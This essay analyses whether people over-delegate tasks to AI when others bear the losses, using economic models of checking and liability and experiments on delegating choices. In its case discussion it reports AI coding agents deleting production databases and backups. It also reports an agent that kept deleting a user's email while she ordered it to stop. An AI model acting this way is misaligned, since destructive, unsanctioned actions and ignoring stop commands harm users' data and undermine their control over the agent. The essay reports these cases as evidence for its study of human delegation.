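# Who bears the cost as a predictor of over-delegation to AI

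## The claim and how to test it

A person or organisation delegates to an AI system by handing it a task or decision, with or without human checking. When the system makes a mistake, the loss may fall on the person who delegated, a client or sometimes a stranger. One hypothesis is that people delegate too much mainly when others bear the losses from errors, or when they feel they have little to lose themselves. This seems to imply that self-interest will stop people from giving AI systems unchecked control over anything they would hate to lose.

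Two recent cases show the contrast behind the hypothesis. In June 2025 a defence lawyer in a New York trademark suit, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The other side and the judge had to deal with the invented cases. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, so the client lost the case.

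The same month, Alexey Grigorev, a developer who runs online courses, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata. He let the agent run Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure using a file that describes what exists. The agent swapped in an older file, which described his live course platform, and then ran the command that deletes everything in the file. This deleted the database, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and every backup he could see. Amazon's support staff found a copy on their side and restored it after 24 hours.

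The lawyer's case doesn't quite fit the label "others pay", nor does the developer's quite fit "the delegator pays". In October 2026 the court ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, so he bore part of the loss. Grigorev's students stood to lose work that they had never agreed to entrust to an agent. Mixed cases are common enough that the terms need careful definitions.

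### The terms

The delegator is the person or organisation that hands over the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as assigning authority and responsibility, including who answers for the outcome, as well as dividing up work. Checking is the effort the delegator spends reviewing, approving or correcting what the system does.

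Over-delegation means giving a system more freedom, or checking it less, than its reliability and the possible loss to everyone affected justify. The outcome alone does not show whether someone over-delegated, since a sensible risk can turn out badly and an excessive one can turn out well. If only the delegator's own loss counted, someone who carelessly let a system ruin a stranger, but lost nothing himself, would not count as over-delegating.

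The cost bearer is whoever suffers the loss, and a third party is someone affected by the work who did not choose to delegate it. The cost share is the fraction of the total loss that falls on the delegator, from 0 to 1, after any fines, damages or refunds. Values in between are ordinary. When a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, the 30-hour outage hurt both the company and its customers, as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records. (Tom's Hardware later reported that the hosting provider had recovered the data.)

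Felt stakes are how much the delegator believes he or she could lose. They can differ from the true stakes, and they can also vary independently of the cost share. Someone who would bear 1% of a $10 million loss has a lower cost share than someone who would bear all of a $2,000 loss, but has much more reason to be careful, because $100,000 is at risk. Grigorev's felt stakes were evidently far lower than his true stakes, which were years of irreplaceable data. He assumed that daily backups would survive whatever happened to the database, and he had put the new website into the same cloud setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

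### Three claims that are easy to run together

The hypothesis and the forecast attached to it contain three separate claims:

1. The cost-bearer claim: people over-delegate more when third parties pay for the errors.
2. The felt-stakes claim: people over-delegate more when the stakes feel low to them.
3. The willingness brake: where the stakes are high and the delegator bears the cost, people's reluctance to delegate will limit the autonomy of AI systems, whatever the systems can do.

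The cost-bearer claim and the felt-stakes claim are comparisons. The willingness brake is a claim about the level of over-delegation, so a comparison alone can't establish it. Suppose people reviewing an agent's work let through 40 of every 100 serious errors when a customer bears the loss, and 25 when they bear it themselves. The cost-bearer claim would then be true by a wide margin, but reviewers would still let through a quarter of the serious errors when the loss is their own.

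Bearing more of the cost restrains delegation only if delegators realise they will bear it, have a roughly accurate sense of the stakes, and take precautions that actually prevent the loss. Grigorev did not meet the second condition. The lawyer in Flycatcher is a stranger case because the prospect of sanctions was obvious. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* reports that after the court ordered him to explain the false citations, he submitted a further brief with another false citation, and the judge concluded that the threat of sanctions had not dissuaded him. His case is extreme and is weak evidence about the average lawyer, but it shows that a person's share of the cost can rise without leading to even minimal checking.

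Even if people who bear the consequences of their own errors never over-delegate, it does not follow that the brake holds "whatever the systems can do". More reliable systems justify more freedom, so a perfectly prudent delegator would hand over more each time the systems improved. For the brake to hold, people would have to stay reluctant despite the improvements, which prudence does not require.

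### Why forecasters disagree about the brake

If the risk of losing their own money strongly discourages people from delegating to AI, a system that could run a company's accounts unaided for weeks might still never get the chance, because nobody with money in the company would allow it. Forecasts of what AI systems can do would then be a poor guide to how much independence they will have. If the effect is weak, more capable systems will get more autonomy after only a short delay.

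In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever errors have serious consequences. They draw on their earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most of these still ran on decades-old statistical methods, and they give safety as a major reason. They also describe a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They grant that people will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting risks to be "a natural check against ceding too much control". In their account, this check comes mostly from market forces, since poorly controlled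 AI will make too many errors to be good business.

This is weaker support for the willingness brake than it first appears. A wrong risk score harms the defendant or the child, and a failure of the sepsis tool harms the patient. The court or hospital that adopted the software suffers only indirectly, through lawsuits, regulators or damage to its reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation often enforces the limits they describe, and they mention the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. Slow adoption in these fields is therefore evidence of caution, but not of caution by people protecting their own property. Elsewhere the Knight First Amendment Institute essay comes close to endorsing the cost-bearer claim: in meatpacking, mining and other industries, companies that could push the consequences of poor safety onto others competed by lowering safety standards,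 until regulation made them bear those consequences. When Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the blog that continues the essay, they named the need to build products, change workflows and navigate regulation as speed limits, but not personal reluctance.

The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative ones. A doctor can open ChatGPT without the meetings, contracts and training that a hospital needs when it buys a sepsis tool. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

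These figures show that an institution's caution may not restrain the people who work there, but they don't show over-delegation. In the reply's description of medical use, a doctor types in a treatment plan and asks whether the model sees any red flags. The doctor still makes the decision, and the model arguably adds a check. Here too, patients and clients bear much of the harm from a mistake. Both camps therefore argue largely from work in which outsiders bear the harm, while the predicted brake on delegation applies to people who bear it themselves.

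The two camps have since narrowed their dispute. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree that until AI can do virtually everything that top human workers can, industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable enough and build the infrastructure around them. They also agree that AI systems may still be unusable in high-assurance settings in 2029. This reluctance ends when the evidence of reliability is good enough. Their agreement leaves open how much people hand over before that evidence exists, and whether they wait longer when they would bear the loss themselves.

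### The ideal test and four confounders

A clean test would keep the task, the system's reliability and the size of the loss the same, and vary only who bears the cost. Suppose an AI system processes the same 200 invoices for each of several hundred clerks, making the same errors each time, and every wrong payment a clerk approves costs somebody $50. A coin toss decides whether the $50 comes out of the clerk's pay or is charged to a supplier. The researcher records how long each clerk spends checking and how many wrong payments each one approves.

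A difference between the two groups would be evidence about the cost-bearer claim. To test the felt-stakes claim, the researcher could ask everyone what they think they could lose, then raise the loss to $500 for some of the self-paying clerks. To test the brake, the researcher would need to compare the number of errors the self-paying clerks still approve at the highest stakes with the number adequate checking would have caught, and count how many of these clerks decline to use the system at all. The researcher would also need to repeat the test with a better system to see whether the refusals continue.

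Real cases differ in much more than who pays, and four of the differences can pass for an effect of the cost bearer.

People may over-delegate simply because they misjudge how reliable a system is. Tomašev and colleagues call matching trust to a system's true capabilities "trust calibration", and observe that this is hard when models are overconfident even while wrong. Grigorev let the destructive command run because the agent's reasoning seemed sound to him: Terraform had created the resources, so Terraform should remove them. He misjudged the system and the situation, and might have made the same mistake whoever owned the database. This explanation fits the lawyer's case less well, because the judge found that he knew, or was aware of a high probability, that his way of using AI would produce faulty citations.

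Some delegators cannot check effectively, however much they care. A lawyer can look up a case, but it is harder to see where a long series of infrastructure commands is heading. Grigorev, for example, did not notice the agent unpacking the archive that held the older file. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that this problem is built into most agents. Users approve single operations, but the harm arises from the whole sequence, so a record of forty-seven approvals may not show where they lead. Huang also describes a researcher at Meta whose agent kept deleting her email while she sent it commands to stop, even though the loss was hers and she was watching.

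The benefit of delegating also varies. Someone who saves a week by skipping the review will accept more risk than someone who saves ten minutes, whoever bears the cost of the errors. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that requiring human approval of every action removes so much of the gain from automation that the reviewer starts approving actions without scrutiny, or a less careful competitor wins. Sometimes the benefit is just satisfying the boss. Huang reports that Amazon set a target for its engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. If automation also saves most on the tasks that affect outsiders, the savings could produce the whole pattern that the hypothesis attributes to who bears the cost.

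Finally, not all failures become known. The AI Futures Project remarks that lawyers' widespread use of ChatGPT comes to public attention only when they cite cases that do not exist. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look for such citations and report them, and judges publish their orders. A developer who wipes his own files can restore them and tell nobody; we know about Grigorev's case because he chose to write about it. A count of public cases will therefore tend to favour the cost-bearer claim even if it is false. Some harms to outsiders also go unreported, because they are spread thinly over people who never learn that an AI system made the decision. This biases the count in the other direction, and it is hard to say in general which bias is larger.

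Some kinds of evidence handle these problems better than others. Economic theory can show how much checking a delegator who calculates correctly would do at each cost share, but not whether people calculate that way. Experiments can randomly assign who bears the cost and count how often people accept wrong AI advice (overreliance), but the sums are usually too small to settle anything about high stakes. Records such as usage logs, accident reports and the court files of lawyers and people who represented themselves can show what people do when the losses are real, but with all four confounders mixed in. Surveys and interviews can show what people say they would delegate. For example, Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Fortune (2026) that he was not sure he would have an agent answer customer feedback while he slept.

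## What economic models predict when someone else pays

An employee at a small firm can review the payments an AI system has prepared or send them unchecked. Reviewing them takes time but catches some errors, which saves somebody money, though not always the firm. Economists call a loss that falls on people outside a decision an externality. They generally expect people to take too little care when others bear most of the loss from carelessness.

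### The decision to check

Suppose that checking costs c and lowers the probability of an error by d. An error costs L in total, and the delegator's cost share is a. Checking then prevents an expected loss of d·L, of which the delegator would have paid a·d·L. Society gains from checking when

d·L > c

but a delegator who considers only their own money checks when

a·d·L > c.

The two conditions are the same when a is 1. When a is less than 1, checking can be worthwhile overall but not for the person who would have to do it.

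For example, if checking cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, d is 4 percentage points. An error costs $1,000 (L) and a check costs $20 (c). Each check prevents an expected loss of $40, so a delegator who bears the whole loss will check. A delegator who bears 30% of the loss would spend $20 to save $12, and so skips the check. This leaves the delegator $8 better off and everyone else $28 worse off. The break-even share is c divided by d·L, which here is 50%.

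With these numbers, the decision changes when someone's share rises from 40% to 60%, but not when it rises from 10% to 40%. Real delegators have different checking costs and can check a little or a lot, so the change should be more gradual across a group. But an experiment that compares a 60% share with a 100% share could find no effect even if everyone behaved as the model describes.

Whether the delegator checks also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the error rates and the $20 cost of checking stay fixed, checking is worthwhile for society once an error costs more than $500, but a delegator who bears 30% of the loss starts checking only at about $1,667. Who pays therefore affects the decision only between those two amounts. This result assumes that checking costs no more when the stakes are high, which is often false because a large contract takes longer to read than an invoice.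 If checking always cost 2% of the possible loss, the break-even share would be 50% at every size, and higher stakes would not make up for a low share.

### Skipping the check by mistake

A delegator who bears all the costs may still skip a worthwhile check, because it is easy to underestimate how much checking helps. Suppose the delegator knows that checking catches four errors in five, but thinks the system errs 1% of the time when it really errs 5% of the time. The delegator will then believe that checking lowers the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which saves $8. That is less than the check costs, so the delegator skips it and loses $20 on average.

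An observer who saw only that nobody had checked could not distinguish this delegator, who bears the full loss but has the wrong error rate in mind, from the one who bears 30%. Over-delegating leaves the 30% delegator better off and the mistaken one worse off. Making the 30% delegator bear the full loss would solve the problem in that case, but it would not help the mistaken delegator, who already bears it. Accurate information about the system would help the mistaken delegator but would not make the other one more careful.

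The mistaken delegator also checks, but only when an error costs more than $2,500. Between $500 and $2,500, this person over-delegates even though they bear the whole cost of an error themselves. The table shows the combinations, using the same error rates and cost of checking as above. The last row adds some concern for other people, which the next part explains.

| Delegator | Saving they see when L is $1,000 | Do they check? | Loss at which they start checking |
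|---|---|---|---|
| Bears everything, knows the error rates | $40 | Yes | $500 |
| Bears 30%, knows the error rates | $12 | No | $1,667 |
| Bears everything, thinks checking removes 0.8 points | $8 | No | $2,500 |
| Bears 30%, thinks checking removes 0.8 points | $2.40 | No | $8,333 |
| Bears 30%, counts others' losses at 40% | $23.20 | Yes | $862 |

Mistakes can also cancel out. A delegator who bears 40% of the loss and thinks that checking removes 6 points of error expects to save $24 by checking, and does so. The decision is right because an exaggerated fear of the system offsets the low share of the loss. Someone who studied only delegators like this would wrongly conclude that the cost share does not matter.

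There is also a limit to how much self-interest could strengthen the willingness brake. Suppose a better system errs 1% of the time, as the delegator wrongly believed the old one did, and checking still catches four errors in five. Checking then saves $8 on average and costs $20, so a delegator who bears the whole loss and calculates correctly will stop checking.

### How much people care about other people's losses

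So far the delegator has been entirely selfish. Let b be the weight that the delegator puts on a dollar lost by someone else, compared with a dollar of their own. The delegator counts their own share in full and the remaining 1 − a at the weight b, so the effective share is

a + b(1 − a).

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, the effective share is 0.58. The delegator sees a saving of $23.20 and checks, although more than half of the benefit goes to others. In this example, the delegator checks whenever b is above about 0.29. If b were 1, it would make no difference who paid. The cost-bearer claim therefore holds only if b is well below 1, at least for the kinds of harm that delegated work causes.

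*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) found a b of about 2 in an experiment where people traded money against mildly painful electric shocks. According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, the researchers randomly assigned 160 adults to be deciders or receivers, in 80 anonymous pairs. Each decider sat alone at a computer and made at least 150 choices, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The money was always for the decider, but the shocks were for the decider in half of the choices and for the receiver in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

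Deciders gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the stranger. To accept additional shocks, they wanted 30p for each of their own and 50p for each of the stranger's. Someone who treated financial losses this way, weighting other people's twice as heavily as their own (b = 2), would have an effective share of 1.7 if their cost share were 0.3. They would pay up to $68 for a check that saves everyone together only $40, so they would check too much.

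The basic finding has held up in the same setting. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, a follow-up from the same research group, people given a placebo paid an extra 10p per shock to protect others. It is much less clear that the finding applies to checking an AI system's work.

Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, repeated the task with 80 deciders and added choices in which causing more shocks reduced the money the decider lost. Deciders showed the extra concern for strangers when they could gain money, but not when they were trying to avoid losing it. Checking is arguably closer to avoiding a loss, because the delegator gives up time or money to prevent harm. This suggests a b of about 1 rather than 2, which is still high enough that it wouldn't matter who bears the cost.

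But checking is also a chore, and people seem less willing to accept discomfort for others than to give up money for them. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, by Volz and colleagues (2017), replicated the extra concern for strangers' pain, but also found that people were less willing to suffer shocks for someone else's profit than for their own. The paper calls the overall pattern "egoistically biased altruism". A delegator who spends an evening reviewing an agent's work to protect a customer's money is in a similar position to someone taking shocks for another person's profit.

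Crockett's deciders also knew exactly how many shocks they would cause, while a delegator who skips a check adds a few percentage points to the chance of a loss. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, Loued‐Khenissi, Martin‐Brevet and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the task with 63 pairs in which pain was only probable. Deciders could bid up to 20 monetary units for pain relief, and on average they bid 9.53 for a stranger and 8.06 for themselves. They also gambled less with a stranger's pain than with their own. However, the more uncertain the pain was, the lower they rated the stranger's pain, while they rated their own slightly higher.

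People may care less about someone else's money than about someone else's pain. Crockett's participants, who paid double to spare a stranger pain, donated an average of only 20% of their winnings to charity when given the chance. This doesn't translate directly into a value for b, because people may have many reasons for keeping what they earned, but it is relevant because most losses from delegated work are financial.

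Many other studies have tested whether people take more risks for others than for themselves. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) combined many of them in a meta-analysis. Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports that the meta-analysis found people less cautious for others, by an average of only 0.10 standard deviations. If you randomly picked one person choosing for themselves and another choosing for someone else, the second would take more risk about 53% of the time.

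Other reviews disagree on whether people take more or fewer risks when deciding for others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. People took more risks for others in social matters, such as whether a friend should ask someone out, and fewer in medical ones. With money, they took more risks for others when choosing between gains and fewer when choosing between losses. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) reproduces the abstract of a meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov, who found that people were 0.33 standard deviations more cautious for others where losses were possible, with no significant difference where people could only gain.

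Professionals who make such choices for a living might behave differently. Mayiwar gave 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, managers and other workers a hypothetical choice between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. He found no consistent difference between choices made for oneself and those made for others. His four experiments were large enough to detect the much bigger effects that Polman and Wu had found in similar high-stakes scenarios, but not an effect of 0.10.

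These results are weaker evidence about over-delegation than they seem. In most of the studies, the person who receives the bad outcome would also have received the good one. A financial adviser who picks a risky pension, for example, exposes the client to both the losses and the gains. But a delegator who skips a check keeps the saved time and leaves the risk with someone else. Crockett's experiment separates benefit from harm in this way and the risk studies mostly don't, so their tiny average effect could coexist with a large effect of who bears the harm. However, Crockett's experiment used electric shocks, which are a poor proxy for financial losses. For ordinary financial losses to strangers, I think b could plausibly fall on either side of 0.29.

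### How liability raises the delegator's share

If the law makes a careless delegator compensate the people they harm, *a* rises and the selfish calculation moves closer to the right one. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two main ways of doing this. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks reasonable.

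In the running example, suppose outsiders suffer the whole $1,000 loss unless a court makes the firm pay. Under strict liability, a firm that skips the check expects to pay $50 in damages (5% of $1,000). Checking costs $20 and lowers expected damages to $10, for a total of $30, so the firm checks. Under negligence, the court treats the check as reasonable care because it costs $20 and prevents $40 of expected harm. The firm can spend $20 and owe nothing, or skip the check and expect to pay $50, so it again checks.

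Negligence and strict liability differ in how much work they lead the firm to delegate. Suppose that delegating a task to the AI system is worth $25 to the firm, before the cost of checking and errors. Even with checking, the task costs society $30, made up of $20 for the check and $10 in remaining expected harm, so the firm should not delegate it. Under negligence, a firm that checks pays only the $20 and outsiders bear the remaining harm. It gains $5 by delegating, so it over-delegates even though it does all the checking it should. Under strict liability, it would pay the full $30 and lose $5, so it doesn't delegate.

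*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to AI. In its model, a decision maker such as a doctor or engineer can pay to check an AI recommendation before doing something that might harm third parties. Some recommendations rest on false information and are no better than a coin toss. Checking catches some of these and never raises a false alarm. A bad outcome also hurts the decision maker, through a damaged reputation or concern for the victims, and this harm plays much the same role as b.

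De Chiara and colleagues show that making the decision maker liable for the harm gives them the right incentive to check. Making the developer liable weakens that incentive, because decision makers can then shift the blame by using the AI. Developer liability can also make people use AI too little. A doctor who foresees that she will have little reason to check may avoid the system, because a wrong diagnosis would still hurt her reputation.

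But liability also motivates the developer to make the system accurate, since buyers in the model cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the decision maker should be liable only when getting them to check is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough, checking can stop and liability should move to the developer. They also find that better technology can make outcomes worse if it leads decision makers to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. The model assumes that users do not misjudge the risks, so it does not cover a delegator who bears all the losses but is wrong about the error rate.

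*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how existing US rules about human agents might make people liable when they delegate to AI agents. A delegator could be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent without reasonable precautions, or for failing to supervise it. Courts could also hold the delegator responsible for the agent's wrongdoing, as they hold employers responsible for employees (vicarious liability). This requires enough control over the agent, so clients are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors. If courts applied that distinction to AI, a delegator who gave an agent more freedom might be harder to hold vicariously liable, but could still be liable for poor supervision.

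In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law, which governs compensation for harm, needs adjustments rather than replacement. He contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a patient who does not know a hospital is using AI on them. The driver has some control over the risk, while the patient depends on the law to make the hospital careful.

### Where liability fails

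Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) discusses two reasons why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to deter harm. The person who caused the harm may not be sued, or may be unable to pay.

Victims often don't know that an AI system made the decision that harmed them, or can't prove it. If only 30% of them discover what happened and win compensation, a strictly liable firm expects to pay 30% of the harm. Checking then saves the firm $12, which is less than the check costs, so it skips the check. Courts could in principle make up for this by awarding about $3,333 for each $1,000 of harm, but they would need to know what share of cases go undiscovered. Invented legal citations are an exception, since opposing lawyers look for them.

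Proving causation can be difficult even when the victim knows about the AI. Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment, and thinks courts can use similar solutions. Negligence cases also require evidence about how carefully someone checked. A log of approvals might make a person who approved every request without checking look diligent.

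A firm that harms many people slightly may never pay any of them unless they sue together, because it isn't worth paying a lawyer $3,000 to recover $1,000. The firm's share of the cost can therefore be close to zero even when the total harm is large.

The opposite problem arises when the harm is larger than everything the delegator owns. Suppose an error would cost $1 million, a check costs $20,000, and the error rates are as before. Checking would prevent $40,000 of expected harm. But a startup with $300,000 can't lose more than that, so checking would save it only $12,000 on average, and it skips the check. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005) on this problem. If users can pay for the harm and can see how much manufacturers invest in safety, making users solely liable works well. If users can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

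Contracts can also reduce the share of the cost that the delegator bears. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material that its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement. The promise also gives customers less reason to check the material for infringement themselves.

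That may be sensible if the customer could not have found the problem. When checking is ineffective, d is close to zero, and checking is not worthwhile whatever share of the cost the customer bears. Gabison and Xian note that users may be unable to recognise or fix a defect in an agent, which is an argument for making the provider liable. Making such users fully liable could still persuade them not to delegate at all.

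### Safer cars and pedestrians

A delegator's share can also fall because something protects only the delegator. For example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers respond to seat belts and other safety equipment by driving less carefully, which endangers pedestrians.

The checking model shows how this could happen. Suppose careful driving costs $20 in time and lowers the probability of a crash from 5% to 1%, and a crash costs the driver $600 and a pedestrian $400. Careful driving saves the driver $24 in expected crash losses, so a selfish driver drives carefully. If a seat belt reduces the driver's loss to $200, careful driving saves only $8, so the driver speeds up, and the pedestrian's expected loss rises from $4 to $20. The total cost, including the driver's time, is $30 both before and after, so the driver's gain comes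 entirely at the pedestrian's expense. Someone who backs up their own files but not their customers' files has a similar incentive to supervise an AI agent less.

Peltzman studied US road deaths after the federal government began requiring safety equipment in cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment, but he concluded that changes in driving had cancelled almost all of this benefit. His data over time suggested that the equipment had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths, though his comparison between states did not show that pattern.

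Later researchers mostly found a much smaller effect. Leon Robertson reanalysed Peltzman's data in 1977 and reported errors. He also reported that the model failed to predict death rates even before the regulations. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used differences in when US states introduced seat belt laws. They found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths among car occupants, with no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

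The seat belt evidence counts against the idea that people quickly become careless whenever they have less to lose. Perhaps drivers barely notice how much a belt protects them, or drive largely by habit, or care about not killing anyone. But a belted driver who hits a pedestrian still faces the police, a lawsuit and a damaged car, so this evidence covers only a partial reduction in what the driver can lose. Seat belts also leave all the driving to the driver, whereas driver-assistance systems take over some of it.

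## Experiments in which the outcome falls on another person

A delegator who bears none of the cost of a bad result has no financial reason to care whether an AI system does a job well. In several experiments that come close to this situation, participants choose whether to hand a task to a machine, and the result mostly affects what a stranger or a charity receives. Delegating usually also saves effort, so a purely selfish participant would delegate nearly every task. But in the experiments with real money, participants used a machine 17% to 56% of the time, depending on the task. Many evidently cared about the result or wanted to decide for themselves.

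### How often people delegate

*Rage against the Machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) reports an early laboratory experiment in which people strongly disliked giving an algorithm a task that determined someone else's pay. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) notes that this experiment measured how far participants trusted the algorithm and how useful they thought it was, but could not establish why they avoided it. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people also disapprove of machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turn out well.

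But people can easily disapprove of a machine when someone else has to make the decision. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) had participants make the decision themselves, choosing between two real donations. If the participant did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. The participant could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. The choice did not affect the participant's pay, and the researchers carried out about one choice in ten.

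Before choosing, participants could delegate. A random half could delegate to an AI and the other half to another participant, whose own decision the researchers would copy. Nobody who delegated would find out which charity received the money. Participants also learned nothing about how the AI worked. (It was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of people who decided for themselves.)

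In the first study, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to another person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to another person. The two studies had 5,639 participants in total. To test whether people avoided the human delegate because they did not want to burden a stranger, Hüholt and Szech ran a further study in which some participants read an explicit assurance that the other person had already decided and would have nothing more to do. About 11% to 12% delegated to a human with or without the assurance, compared with 18.6% who delegated to the AI.

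The first study also asked people why they had delegated. Out of 400 people in each group, 68 delegated to the AI and 27 to a human. Of those who chose the AI, 44% (30 people) said it would make a better decision, and 19% (13 people) said they wanted to hand over responsibility. For those who chose a human, the figures were 4% (one person) and 44% (12 people). Almost as many people wanted to pass responsibility to a human as to the AI, and the percentages differ because fewer people delegated to a human. If we take people at their word, the AI attracted more of them mainly because they thought it would choose well.

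### Convenient beliefs about the AI

Hüholt and Szech don't fully accept participants' explanations. They suspect that participants wanted to avoid a difficult choice and convinced themselves that the AI was good at making it. Participants knew nothing about the AI, so they were free to imagine that it was wise, which is harder to believe of a randomly chosen stranger. Economists call this kind of ambiguity "moral wiggle room" because it lets people do what suits them and still think well of themselves.

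The second study tested the idea by making the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. If people's opinions of AI were sincere and settled, they shouldn't depend on whether the donation was real. After the decision, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how well AI can make such choices. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a human, it was 2.47 in both cases.

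Delegation also changed when the donation was real. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.92% to 29.74%, while delegation to a human fell from 20.67% to 15.93%. The researchers had not predicted the fall, which was larger than the rise.

This is decent evidence that people adjust their beliefs to suit themselves, but the adjustment was less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. The ratings also came after the decision, so people may have raised their opinion of the AI and therefore delegated, or delegated first and then raised their opinion to justify it. Only in the first case would the belief lead to more delegation.

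Saving effort could also explain some of the rise in delegation to the AI, though not the fall in delegation to humans. In the hypothetical version, participants who said they would decide for themselves never had to choose a charity, so delegating saved no work. In the real version, delegating spared participants from making a choice against a 20-second countdown.

If self-serving beliefs are common outside the laboratory, who bears the cost may affect how people judge an AI's reliability. The cost-bearer claim would then overlap with one of its main alternatives, that people over-delegate because they misjudge reliability. Consider a manager who would rather not read 300 job applications. If a bad decision hurts only the applicants, he can believe that the screening software is excellent at no risk to himself. Giving him accurate error rates might then change his behavior less than the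 model of checking implies, since he has a motive to explain them away. A researcher who compared only managers with the same opinion of the software would therefore underestimate how much it matters who bears the cost.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the willingness brake, the idea that people become more reluctant to delegate as the stakes rise. In the second study, 16.8% of those who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. People may keep easy decisions and try to avoid the ones that trouble them. However, someone who has just delegated a decision has a reason to call it difficult, so delegating may partly explain the reported difficulty. The stakes were also moral, since a participant who chose badly might feel guilty but would not lose money.

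Even in the condition with the most delegation, about 70% of people decided for themselves. No version of the experiment made participants pay, so the 30% who delegated can't be compared with a group that had its own money at stake. People might have delegated just as often with their own money, or much less.

The experiment also cannot show whether anyone over-delegated. The independent charity evaluator GiveWell rated both charities among the best places to donate, and reasonable people could prefer either. The AI imitated other participants' choices, so delegating to it probably made little difference to the children on average. The experiment measures how much people want to pass on a moral decision, which is only one part of over-delegation.

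### When the delegator shares the consequences

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied a case in which both the delegator and another person could gain or lose. Their 2,905 participants played five standard economic games in pairs, and some could let an early version of ChatGPT decide for them. In some groups, the other player could respond differently to a human and to ChatGPT, while in others the other player could not tell which had decided. Participants delegated 38% of decisions when the delegation was open and 41% when it was hidden.

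People trusted their partner with money 74% of the time when the partner made the decision personally, but only 62% of the time when they knew ChatGPT was making it. They also offered the partner slightly less in a game about dividing ten units of money (4.53 rather than 4.81). When they did not know who was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards humans. Hiding the delegation therefore spared delegators this less favourable treatment, yet delegation rose by only three percentage points. Participants may not have foreseen how others would react, so this is weak evidence that they would ignore a penalty they knew about.

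In the trust game, a player with five units of money decides whether to send two of them to a partner. The researchers triple whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to give back, so the player loses money if the partner returns less than two units. Even so, participants let ChatGPT make the player's decision 51% of the time when delegation was open and 55% when it was hidden, well above the average for all the games.

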